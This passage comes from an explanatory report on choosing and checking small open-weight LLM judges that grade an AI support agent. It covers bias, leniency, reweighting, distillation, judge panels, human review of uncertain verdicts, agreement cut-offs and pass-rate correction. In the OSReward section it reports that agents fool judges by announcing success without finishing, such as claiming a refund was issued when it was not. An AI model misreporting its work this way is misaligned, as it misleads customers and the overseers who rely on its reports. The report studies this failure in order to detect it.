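Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho, so the results are closer than they first appear. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite each have a rho of 0.97, about the same as the judges in *GPBam* and *ARE-bench*. Luna's rho is still only 0.22.

Han and Kim also compared judges with people, while *GPBam* and *ARE-bench* mostly compared judges with each other. If judges share preferences that people lack, as Arena's analysis suggests they may, two judges can agree on a ranking that differs from the public's. Agreement between judges is the right comparison for a company that only wants to know whether a local judge will pick the same winner as its old closed one.

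How closely judges agree on a ranking depends heavily on how far apart the systems are in quality. Scores in *GPBam* run from 5 to 76 out of 100, and no competent judge will confuse the top with the bottom. Among the models in third to eighteenth place, which are within 18 points of each other, the rank correlation between the gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek judges is only about 0.7 (calculated from the published averages), compared with 0.95 for the full list.

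Arena found the same dependence with AutoEval, a model it trained on millions of votes to predict which reply users will prefer. For models released after its training data ends, AutoEval's ranking has a correlation above 0.98 with the live ranking. In head-to-head comparisons, it picks the better model more than 90% of the time when the two are over 10 rating points apart, and every time when they are over 15 points apart. Within 5 points, even the human votes aren't enough to tell the two apart. AutoEval isn't a prompted judge, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well an off-the-shelf model would do.

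When two systems are far apart, random error is unlikely to reverse their order, but a large enough bias in the judge still can. In *DSArena* (2026), where people compare AI-written data-analysis reports, Claude Opus 5 leads the next model by 133 rating points, equivalent to winning about 68% of their contests. A judge would need a bias of more than 18 percentage points to reverse that result. Luna's bias towards Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's study was larger than that, although here it would have favoured Claude Opus 5.

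How to interpret a rank correlation depends on the number of systems ranked. When two neighbours swap places in a ranking of seven, Spearman's rho falls by 0.036. In a ranking of 32 it falls by less than 0.0004, so swapping ten separate pairs of neighbours would still leave it above 0.99. For a company choosing between two agents, a high correlation on a long leaderboard is therefore little evidence of whether changing the judge would reverse their order.

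The wording of the task probably matters too. Han and Kim's judges had to decide which reply "better serves the user's request", so each judge had to weigh accuracy against friendliness or length. A checklist item about whether a script keeps the original method leaves much less to the judge's preferences. In Xu and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b also judged by specific criteria, and its rankings closely matched those of closed judges. But these studies used different systems, judges and standards, so they can't show how much of the stability comes from the checklist.

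When the support company compares two versions of its own agent, they are likely to be close in quality, so it needs a large sample to average out the judge's random errors. If both versions run on the same underlying model, any bias toward that model's family should apply to both and mostly cancel out. This bias is a greater risk when the company compares agents built on models from different developers, especially if one of those models comes from the same family as the judge.

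### Why scores from different judges don't mix

A strict judge preserves the ranking of systems only if it grades all of them. On the items that both judges graded in *ARE-bench*, DeepSeek passed 82% and Qwen passed 88%. If the support company graded its old agent with DeepSeek and its new one with Qwen, it would see a six-point improvement even if the two agents were equally good.

Differences in leniency can be much larger than family preference. *Re-Search* (2026), which tests models with a questioning game about research ideas, uses three open-weight judges. Each rated the model from its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, but one of them, Google's Gemma-4-31B, rated every model about 1.2 points higher. Family preference didn't decide the order, since the Qwen judge ranked its own family last and gpt-oss-120b ranked Gemma second. The difference in leniency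 could easily have decided it if one model's score had come from Gemma and another's from gpt-oss-120b.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the lenient judge's scores doesn't reliably fix this. In *GPBam*, the Qwen judge gave Claude Opus 5's essays an average of 90, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 70. But for each of the four weakest models, the three judges' averages were within five points of each other, and the DeepSeek judge, usually the strictest, was the most lenient. A correction that suits good essays would distort the scores of bad ones, so it is safer to regrade the old agent's conversations with the new judge.

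## Ways to improve a small judge

A company whose hardware limits it to a 4B or 9B judge can still get better verdicts by recombining the judge's observations, training the judge on better verdicts, adding other small judges, or having people check the judge's lowest-confidence verdicts. Researchers have tested versions of all four and found gains, but several are smaller than the gain from switching to a newer or somewhat larger model.

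### Reweighting the judge's observations

Two judges can notice the same differences between two responses and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this to adapt judges without retraining them. The study gave 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets to 21 open-weight judges, which ranged from 0.8B to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge picked the better response in every pair and, separately, compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, verbosity and warmth.

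For one pair of responses to a question about home workouts, eight of the 19 judges in the main analysis preferred response A and eleven preferred response B. Yet all 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated A more insightful. The judges seem to have weighted the two qualities differently. Across the whole collection, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons.

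That figure somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes every comparison where either judge gave no clear answer or changed its answer when the responses swapped places, which left only 22% of comparisons. Agreement was also much lower on the attributes a support company would care about most. It was 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for whether the final answer was correct, while guessing would give about 50%.

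To reweight a judge, Cao and colleagues first turn each attribute into a number. If the judge finds more of the attribute in response A in both orders, the attribute scores +1. If it finds more in B both times, the attribute scores −1, and otherwise it scores 0. A logistic model then combines the 87 scores, d₁ to d₈₇, into a probability that A is better:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

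The weights w set how much each attribute counts, and b is a constant. Cao and colleagues learned them separately for each dataset from labelled pairs, without changing the language model.

Suppose reply A is more accurate but longer, and reply B is more direct. With made-up weights of 1.2 for accuracy, 0.5 for directness and −0.3 for verbosity, z = 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4, so A has a 60% chance of being better. If a company's supervisors strongly prefer short replies, their labels might change the verbosity weight to −1.0. Then z falls to −0.3 and A's chance to 43%, so B wins even though the judge's observations haven't changed.

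### What the labels buy

Before any adaptation, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose with size up to 27B and did not rise further in larger models. Accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels, which come from people, AI models and benchmark answer keys.

| Qwen3.5 judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% |
| 2B | 59.3% |
| 4B | 63.8% |
| 9B | 66.7% |
| 27B | 70.8% |
| 122B | 69.0% |
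| 397B | 69.1% |

The largest judge, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, scored 72.7%, only a point more than Google's Gemma 4 31B. The 27B Qwen may have had a small advantage, because Cao and colleagues used its consistent verdicts to screen the pairs. The two larger Qwen models also use only 10B and 17B parameters for each token, because they are mixture-of-experts models.

Cao and colleagues then compared reweighting with fine-tuning on the same labels. Their fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small add-on file of weights.

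| Method | Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout (109B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting | 32 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Reweighting | 128 | 66.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% | 69.0% |
| Reweighting | 256 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting | all | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
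| Fine-tuning | all | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

Reweighting needs fewer labels. With 32 labels per dataset, it helped the two smallest judges a little and made the other two slightly worse, but with 256 it added 1.7 to 4.1 points and beat fine-tuning on all four judges. A company that grades one kind of call would need only one set of 256 labels, which would take about 13 hours at three minutes a label.

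Fine-tuning did better for the three Qwen judges when it used all the labels, typically about 2,100 per dataset and 35,156 in total. The 4B judge then matched the unadapted Kimi K3, which has 700 times as many parameters. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The gains varied widely between datasets. About two-thirds of the 4B judge's gain from full reweighting came from two of them. On one, a set of paired summaries, its accuracy rose from 34% to 61%. The initial accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, presumably because ties and unreadable replies counted as wrong. A prompt that ruled out ties might have achieved part of that gain without any labels.

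Reweighting also made many judges worse at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, 12 of the 21 judges lost accuracy, including the 4B judge, which lost 15 points, and the 9B judge, which lost 16. The test had only 154 pairs, so the exact losses are uncertain, but it makes sense that a weighted sum of clarity, detail and similar qualities is a poor way to check a proof. The support company should therefore use reweighting to judge service quality and check facts directly, such as whether the agent booked the right date.

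The method runs entirely in-house, but it is slow because comparing two responses on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls to the judge. Cao and colleagues also tried using only the six attributes with the largest weights, which takes 12 calls and brought the 4B judge to 68.6%, compared with 69.5% with all 87. But they needed all the training labels to choose those six, so a company with a few hundred labels might choose worse ones.

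Even with six attributes, a 4B judge does more computation per pair than a 27B judge that gives one verdict, unless the serving software can reuse the computation for the shared text. The 27B judge also scores 70.8% without any labels, so reweighting a 4B judge is mainly worthwhile for a company that can't fit a larger model in memory.

A cheaper option is to name the six attributes in the prompt and ask for a single verdict. This raised the 4B judge to 66.8%, the 9B judge to 68.1% and the 27B judge to 73.3%. For the 27B judge, it worked as well as reweighting on the same six attributes, so a company with a judge of that size should probably try it first.

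### Training on verdicts from a stronger judge

Each example used to fine-tune a judge contains an item and the desired verdict, often with written reasons. Training adjusts the judge's weights to make that reply more probable. People can supply the verdicts, but few companies can afford tens of thousands of human labels, so they usually use a stronger model's verdicts instead, a method called distillation.

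JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 are early examples of trained judges. According to Cao and colleagues, JudgeLM was trained on generated verdicts, and Prometheus 2 was trained to apply criteria written by the user. But in Verma and colleagues' tool-calling study, Prometheus 2 matched closed judges on fewer than half of the scores.

A more recent trained judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, did much better. *OSReward* introduced it to decide whether an agent that operates a computer finished its task. Its input is the agent's thoughts and actions, plus the last five screenshots. The benchmark has 1,019 recorded runs. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

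About two-thirds of all errors by untrained judges came from accepting unfinished tasks as complete, often because the agent ended by announcing success. A support agent could fool a judge in the same way by telling a caller "your refund is on its way" without issuing the refund.

To train OS-Shepherd, the team collected verdicts from several strong judges on many thousands of other runs and kept only the runs on which the judges nearly all agreed, which left about 97,000 training examples. The written reasons for the verdicts came mostly from Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second stage of training used about 3,100 runs, mainly failed ones that the judge recognized as failures on some attempts but not others. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one and 0 for an unreadable one.

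| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% |

Training raised the 9B judge's accuracy by nine points, to the average of the 17 closed judges in the study. That average includes older and cheaper models such as GPT-4o, and the best closed judge is still almost four points more accurate. The trained judge catches far more failures than before but now rejects 13% of successful runs, up from 1%. A company that switched to the trained judge would see its pass rate fall even if its agent stayed the same.

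Once trained, the 35B judge did no better than the 9B one on the full benchmark. It did slightly better on 284 especially difficult runs, with 62.7% accuracy against 60.2%. But 70% of those runs are failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would score higher than both.

The OS-Shepherd models also improved on three older benchmarks of computer-using agents that the team kept out of the training data. On two of them, OSWorld and AndroidWorld, the models agreed with the benchmarks' own checking programs more often than any other open-weight judge. This is good evidence that they learned more than the quirks of one dataset, though all the benchmarks involve the same kind of task.

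A company can download OS-Shepherd and run it in-house. Repeating the training on private calls would be much harder, because the team used 32 Nvidia H200 processors and sent its training runs to closed judges. A company that can't share its calls could use a large open-weight judge as the teacher, or train on invented conversations. No study here measures how much either choice would reduce accuracy.

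### When training narrows a judge

A much smaller experiment shows the risks of training a judge on one subject. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) followed up their comparison of chart judges by training the weak 2B model, Qwen2-VL. They trained it on 9,725 verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro on chart captions and answers, using two Nvidia H100 processors. They then compared the verdicts of the resulting model, ChartJudge-2B, with those of GPT-4o and the 70B LLaVA-Critic.

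| | Qwen2-VL 2B, untrained | ChartJudge-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on answers to chart questions | 54.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement on captions describing a chart's structure | 27.2% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on captions describing its main findings | 3.0% | 52.3% |
| Replies in the right format | 78.9% | 95.9% |
| Verdicts affected by order or length | 63.5% | 79.5% |
| Agreement on descriptions of molecules | 80.3% | 49.5% |

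Part of the gain on charts came from better formatting. The trained judge also became more biased, and its 1-to-5 scores moved further from the reference scores on two of the three sets of charts. On images of molecules, which it hadn't trained on, its agreement with GPT-4o fell by 31 points.

The 3.8B XGen-MM would have been a better choice than the trained ChartJudge-2B. Without further training, it agreed with the two reference judges on 71% to 75% of the chart comparisons. ChartJudge-2B needs only 8 GB of memory, so it may still suit a company with very limited hardware.

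Larger trained judges can fail just as badly when the prompt changes. LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with the reference judges on 77% of answers to chart questions when the prompt named one criterion. When Laskar and colleagues asked it to judge factual correctness and informativeness in the same reply, it scored zero because it didn't follow the new format. They suspect that its training data had no examples with several criteria. A company that trains a judge should therefore keep a set of test items unrelated to the judge's training, compare the trained and untrained versions on them, and repeat the comparison whenever it rewrites the judge prompt.

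Using a closed judge as the teacher may also breach the provider's terms, which commonly forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A judge that only grades a company's own calls hardly competes with a general assistant, but the terms vary between providers and change over time, so the company should get the provider's answer in writing before training. An open-weight teacher avoids this problem, although its licence may have its own conditions.

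### Pooling several small judges

A panel of judges can correct one member's mistake only if most of the others get that item right. It can also do worse than its best member. Suppose one judge is right on 90% of items and two others on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right (44.1%), when the best judge and exactly one of the others are right (37.8%), or when only the two weaker judges are right (4.9%). That adds up to 86.8%, so using the best judge alone would be more accurate.

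Pooling helped slightly in Ruan and colleagues' checklist study, where the judges were closer in quality. Individually, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo 12B had correlations with GPT-4o of 0.65, 0.78 and 0.80. Their majority verdict reached 0.82, only 0.02 above Mistral-Nemo, while Qwen2.5-72B alone reached 0.88. These figures measure closeness to GPT-4o, not accuracy. Taking the majority generally worked better than averaging the judges' scores.

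In *OSReward*, even strong judges gained little from voting. The three best were each right on about 89.5% of runs. If their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right on about 97%. Their actual vote beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tended to fail on the same difficult runs. Laddha and colleagues' juries of small judges gained even less. Choosing models from different developers doesn't solve this, since the 27 judges in the computer-use study agreed almost as closely across model families as within them.

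For 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict, but this is weak evidence that a better way of combining the judges could nearly solve the problem. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that passes everything and one that fails everything would together cover 100% of runs. The pool contained some very lenient judges and some strict ones, so broad coverage was almost guaranteed.

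Knowing where a panel of judges disagrees may be more useful than knowing how it voted. OS-Shepherd dropped the roughly 15% of training runs on which its judges didn't clearly agree. A company can't as easily leave customer calls out of its pass rate, but it can have a person review the ones its judges disagree on.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

A single judge's confidence can also help pick which verdicts people should check, if it is lower when the judge is wrong. Suppose a local judge is right on 80% of verdicts and people are right on 95%. If the company sends a random fifth of the verdicts to people, overall accuracy rises by 3 points, to 83%. If the judge is right on only 55% of its least confident fifth, sending those verdicts instead raises accuracy by 8 points, to 88%, for the same human work.

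The most detailed evidence comes from tests of Jev, a closed decision model, in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured Jev's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen verdict. According to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Jev was right on 47.7% of items when its confidence was below 0.6 and on 99.1% when it was 1.0.

Li and colleagues accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the remaining pairs of responses to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive judge. They set the confidence threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 pairs, 31% of which went to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

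The share of uncertain verdicts depends heavily on the task. It was 25% on RewardBench, 65% on the harder JudgeBench, and 74% in a live test on two new sets of correctness questions. In that test, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but cost only a quarter less.

Using people as the second judge costs far more than using GPT-6. If a support company graded 100,000 calls and sent 31% of them to people who spent three minutes on each, the checking would take 1,550 hours. For a sample of 1,000 calls, it would take about 16 hours. A company that wants a verdict on every call could first send the uncertain ones to a larger local judge, such as gpt-oss-120b, and send people only the calls that are still uncertain.

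It is less clear whether a small open-weight judge's confidence is good enough. Li and colleagues tried eight cheap or open-weight models as the first judge. Only Jev cut the bill by at least 30% on both RewardBench and JudgeBench without losing more than two points of accuracy. But Li and colleagues asked the other language models to state their own probabilities, and models that do this are often overconfident. A company that runs its own judge can instead read the probability the model assigned to each verdict, which may be a better signal. Li and colleagues also report that the best open-weight decision models now match Jev's accuracy.

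The company can test its judge's confidence on about 100 labelled calls, but it should choose the threshold cautiously. In Li and colleagues' simulations, choosing the threshold from the accuracy measured on about 100 labels led to a loss of more than two points of accuracy about 45% of the time. Using the lower end of that measurement's margin of error instead cut the risk to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task cut it to under 1%.

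A confidence threshold doesn't catch mistakes that the judge makes confidently. Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors on preference pairs. Its confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. On long prose without a reference answer, every language model that Li and colleagues tested performed close to chance but was still confident. A judge could easily make the same kind of mistake on a support agent's reply that is polite and detailed but wrong, so people should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

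## How much agreement is enough, and how to check it

Researchers have published several cut-offs for deciding whether to rely on a local judge's verdicts, but each comes from a particular task or group of annotators, and the same judge can pass one and fail another. A company is safer working out how accurate the verdicts need to be for the way it will use them.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

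The best-known cut-off is 80% agreement, roughly the rate at which people agreed with each other in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of MT-Bench. That rate comes from one set of chat replies, with ties left out, but other researchers have since applied it much more widely. For example, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a paper on answering questions about meetings, cites it as evidence that LLM judges can reasonably stand in for people at scale. But on a task where people agree 95% of the time, a judge with 80% agreement is far worse than a person.

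Many papers interpret kappa using the labels that statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced these bands to discuss an example about medical diagnoses and described the divisions as arbitrary.

Kappa falls when failures are rare, so the same judge can also be in different bands on different data. A judge that passes 90% of good calls and fails 80% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.68 ("substantial") with the correct labels if 75% of calls are good, but 0.39 ("fair") if 95% are.

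Klaus Krippendorff, who studied how researchers code texts such as newspaper articles, set stricter limits for his alpha. He advised relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. He also thought the limit should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, but people who quote the two numbers often leave this out. Human annotators often fall short of these limits on the kinds of tasks that LLM judges do. In the main results of *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report alpha among human annotators for 19 datasets, and it reaches 0.667 on only five.

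### Using people as the yardstick

Newer tests compare the judge with a human annotator on the same task. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test whether a judge represents a group of annotators as well as a member of the group does. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the judge agrees with more of the others.

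Suppose three supervisors grade 100 calls and the company sets aside one of them, Ana, to compare with the judge. The judge matches the other two supervisors better than Ana does on 10 calls, Ana matches them better on 15, and they tie on the other 75. Ana is ahead by 5 percentage points. But human labels cost more, so the test adds points to the judge's score: 20 against experts, 15 against skilled annotators or 10 against crowdworkers. With 20 points added, the judge leads by 15, which is three times the standard error, so it beats Ana. With 10 added, it leads by only 5, which could be luck. The company repeats this for the other two supervisors, correcting for multiple comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the group.

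The head start is largest against experts because their time is the most expensive. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts. A company that wants a judge as good as its supervisors should choose a smaller head start.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the source of the 80% figure. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of the eight text-classification and scoring datasets, a small Llama 3.1 model passed on three, and Mistral 7B passed on one.

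Their test needs the same people to label all the items, which is awkward when supervisors work different shifts. Omar and colleagues' test removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much agreement among the three changes. Disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the judge included must be above 0.56. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

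The table shows how many datasets each judge passed with its best prompting technique. The number of datasets attempted varies because some judges can't process images, audio or video.

| Judge | Datasets passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 8 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 17 |
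| Qwen3 14B | 5 of 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 12 |

Gemma 3 12B did as well as one of the two GPT judges, but Google's closed models were well ahead. The largest open-weight judge in the study had 14B parameters, so the results don't show how a 32B or 120B judge would do. The task mattered at least as much as the judge. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on four other datasets.

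One dataset, of small photographs, had correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works, although recognising objects in photographs is very different from grading a phone call.

Neither test is much use when people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test.

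*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test. In the study, 54 judge models and three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers. To pass, a judge's scores first had to correlate at 0.8 or higher with the annotators' average scores. The annotators' average kappa with one another was about 0.8, and the judge's average kappa with them then had to be no more than one standard deviation below that. Of the 43 open-weight judges, 22 passed, compared with 5 of the 11 closed ones. The smallest to pass was the 12B Mistral-Nemo, while GPT-4o and a chat version of GPT-5 failed.

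That cut-off is somewhat imprecise because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and the comparison values vary slightly from judge to judge. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754, a difference too small to justify rejecting a judge.

Comparisons between judges and people also have to use the same measure for both. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and three closed judges mark 341 checklist items from legal answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of items, while the attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. A majority verdict is easier to match than one person's because it filters out individual slips, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 did better than an attorney. If pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of items, each attorney agreed with the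 majority on about 92% on average, though this overstates their agreement because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) avoids the problem by also comparing its judge with each of five experts separately.

All of these tests show whether a judge can replace a typical annotator, but not whether a typical annotator is good enough for the job. If the supervisors miss a third of the calls in which the agent gives out private information, a judge that misses the same calls will pass.

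### Deriving a cut-off from the decision

Two numbers determine how a pass-or-fail judge distorts a pass rate. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good calls it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad calls it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge reports

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

A sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 are realistic for a judge, since the figures Drozdov and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 work out at 0.90 and 0.83. At 0.9 and 0.8, a true pass rate of 75% gives a measured pass rate of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 72.5%.

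The reported rate is close to the true one only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same judge would report 86.5% if the true rate were 95%, and 48% if it were 40%. A judge can therefore match the human pass rate without being accurate.

Now suppose a second agent has a true pass rate of 80%. The judge reports 76%, so a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.5. Collot and colleagues show that the gap always shrinks by the same factor:

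J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

Here J is 0.7. The number of calls needed grows with 1/J², which is about 2. For the 5-point gap to exceed its 95% margin of error, the company needs about 1,200 calls per agent instead of the 530 it would need with perfect labels. That is slightly more than double because the reported pass rates are closer to 50%, where they vary more from sample to sample.

At that size the company would still miss the gap about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, J must be at least

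J = 2.8 × √(v / n) / D

where D is the smallest true gap that matters, n is the number of calls per agent, and v adds up p(1 − p) for the two agents, which comes to about 0.38 here. For a gap of 5 points, J must be about 0.77 with 2,000 calls per agent, but only 0.35 with 10,000. The example judge isn't good enough for the smaller test and is more than good enough for the larger one.

This is also the argument for choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1) / 2. The two values of J correspond to balanced accuracies of 89% and 67%. Unlike kappa, balanced accuracy doesn't change when failures become rarer.

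Collot and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five systems. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew the judges' error rates at random, so many of the simulated judges were worse than guessing, and real candidate judges would probably differ less. More labels helped up to about 1,000 or 2,000 but added little after that.

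The calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every agent. If both agents are right 75% of the time, but the second agent's bad replies are more polite and the judge catches only 70% of them, the judge reports 72.5% for the first agent and 75% for the second, a false gap of 2.5 points.

### Correcting the pass rate

A company that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation above for the true pass rate:

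θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.725 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.75, or 75%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

In practice, the company has to estimate both rates from calls that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a pass rate of 30%. An interval less than 10 points wide then needs about 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers.

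The correction isn't always worth making. Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen calls and the example judge grades another 10,000. The company can then estimate the pass rate in several ways:

| Method | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the 300 human labels | ±4.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±5.4 points |
| Judge's pass rate plus the measured gap | ±4.1 points |
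| The same, with the best weighting | ±3.6 points |

The correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and discards what they show about the pass rate. The third method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's pass rate on the 10,000 calls and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the 300. The method in the last row combines that estimate with the plain human average.

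The sensitivity and specificity correction is more useful when the labelled calls have a different mix of passes and failures from the calls being graded. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased in this case, while other methods don't, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. A company can therefore include extra failures in its labelled set, or use one month's labels to correct the next month's pass rate.

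The correction also widens the false gap caused by a mismatch in error rates. In the example with the more polite agent, correcting both pass rates with the first agent's error rates gives 75% and 78.6%, so the false gap grows from 2.5 points to 3.6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this risk whenever two systems share one set of labels, and finds that it grows as J falls. The company should label calls from each agent separately before it compares corrected rates.

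If the company isn't sure of an error rate, it can try a range of values. With a specificity from 0.75 to 0.85, a reported pass rate of 72.5% corresponds to a true pass rate of 73% to 77%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate more formally and lets them differ between groups of outputs. This method would suit a company whose judge grades bookings more accurately than complaints.

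### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased correction of a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels a company needs by more than half if the judge is right no more often than the system it grades succeeds. This limit holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, provided the judge is right at least half the time.

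The number of labels a judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). The proof shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under these conditions, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

Suppose, for example, that an agent handles 90% of calls correctly, and a judge grades 90% of the good calls and 90% of the bad calls correctly. In 1,000 calls, the judge fails 90 of the 100 bad calls and 90 of the 900 good ones. Half of its fail verdicts are wrong, so they are a fairly weak guide to the agent's failure rate. Here ρ² is 0.39, so the judge saves at most 39% of the labels.

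A judge that is more accurate than the agent may still save less than half of the labels. When the agent succeeds on 75% of its calls, the example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, grades 87.5% of them correctly but saves only 46% of the labels. With both rates at 0.95, it would save 76%.

Dorner and colleagues found savings above half only when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Their models date from 2024, but their proof doesn't depend on which models are used. The proof matters less when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, an agent may get a booking wrong because it misheard the caller, while the judge only has to compare two dates on a screen.

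The limit applies to estimating a pass rate with a given precision. A judge can still save people time in other ways, such as choosing which calls a supervisor should hear.

### Dashboards, releases and safety checks

A mediocre judge is good enough for a dashboard that tracks one agent from week to week. If the true pass rate drops from 75% to 70%, the example judge's measured rate drops from 72.5% to 69%. With 2,000 calls a week, the margin of error on the change is about 2.8 points, so this 3.5-point drop is detectable. The comparison requires the judge's error rates to stay the same over time. The dashboard also shouldn't present 72.5% as the true pass rate.

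To choose which of two agents to release, the company needs a judge whose errors don't favour either one. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee this. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overestimate or underestimate an agent's pass rate by 10 points. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two agents whose pass rates differ by up to 20 points. Real judges rarely reach that extreme, but release candidates often differ by only two or three points. The company should label at least 100 calls from each candidate and check whether the judge's errors favour one of them.

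Checklists need extra care if an agent must satisfy every item. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of satisfied items at random, an answer that satisfies all nine items on a list will pass only 39% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro partly for this reason. Both models agreed with the attorneys on 87.4% of items, but Gemini's mistakes were mostly failing items that the attorneys had passed, and its pass rate was almost seven points below the attorneys'.

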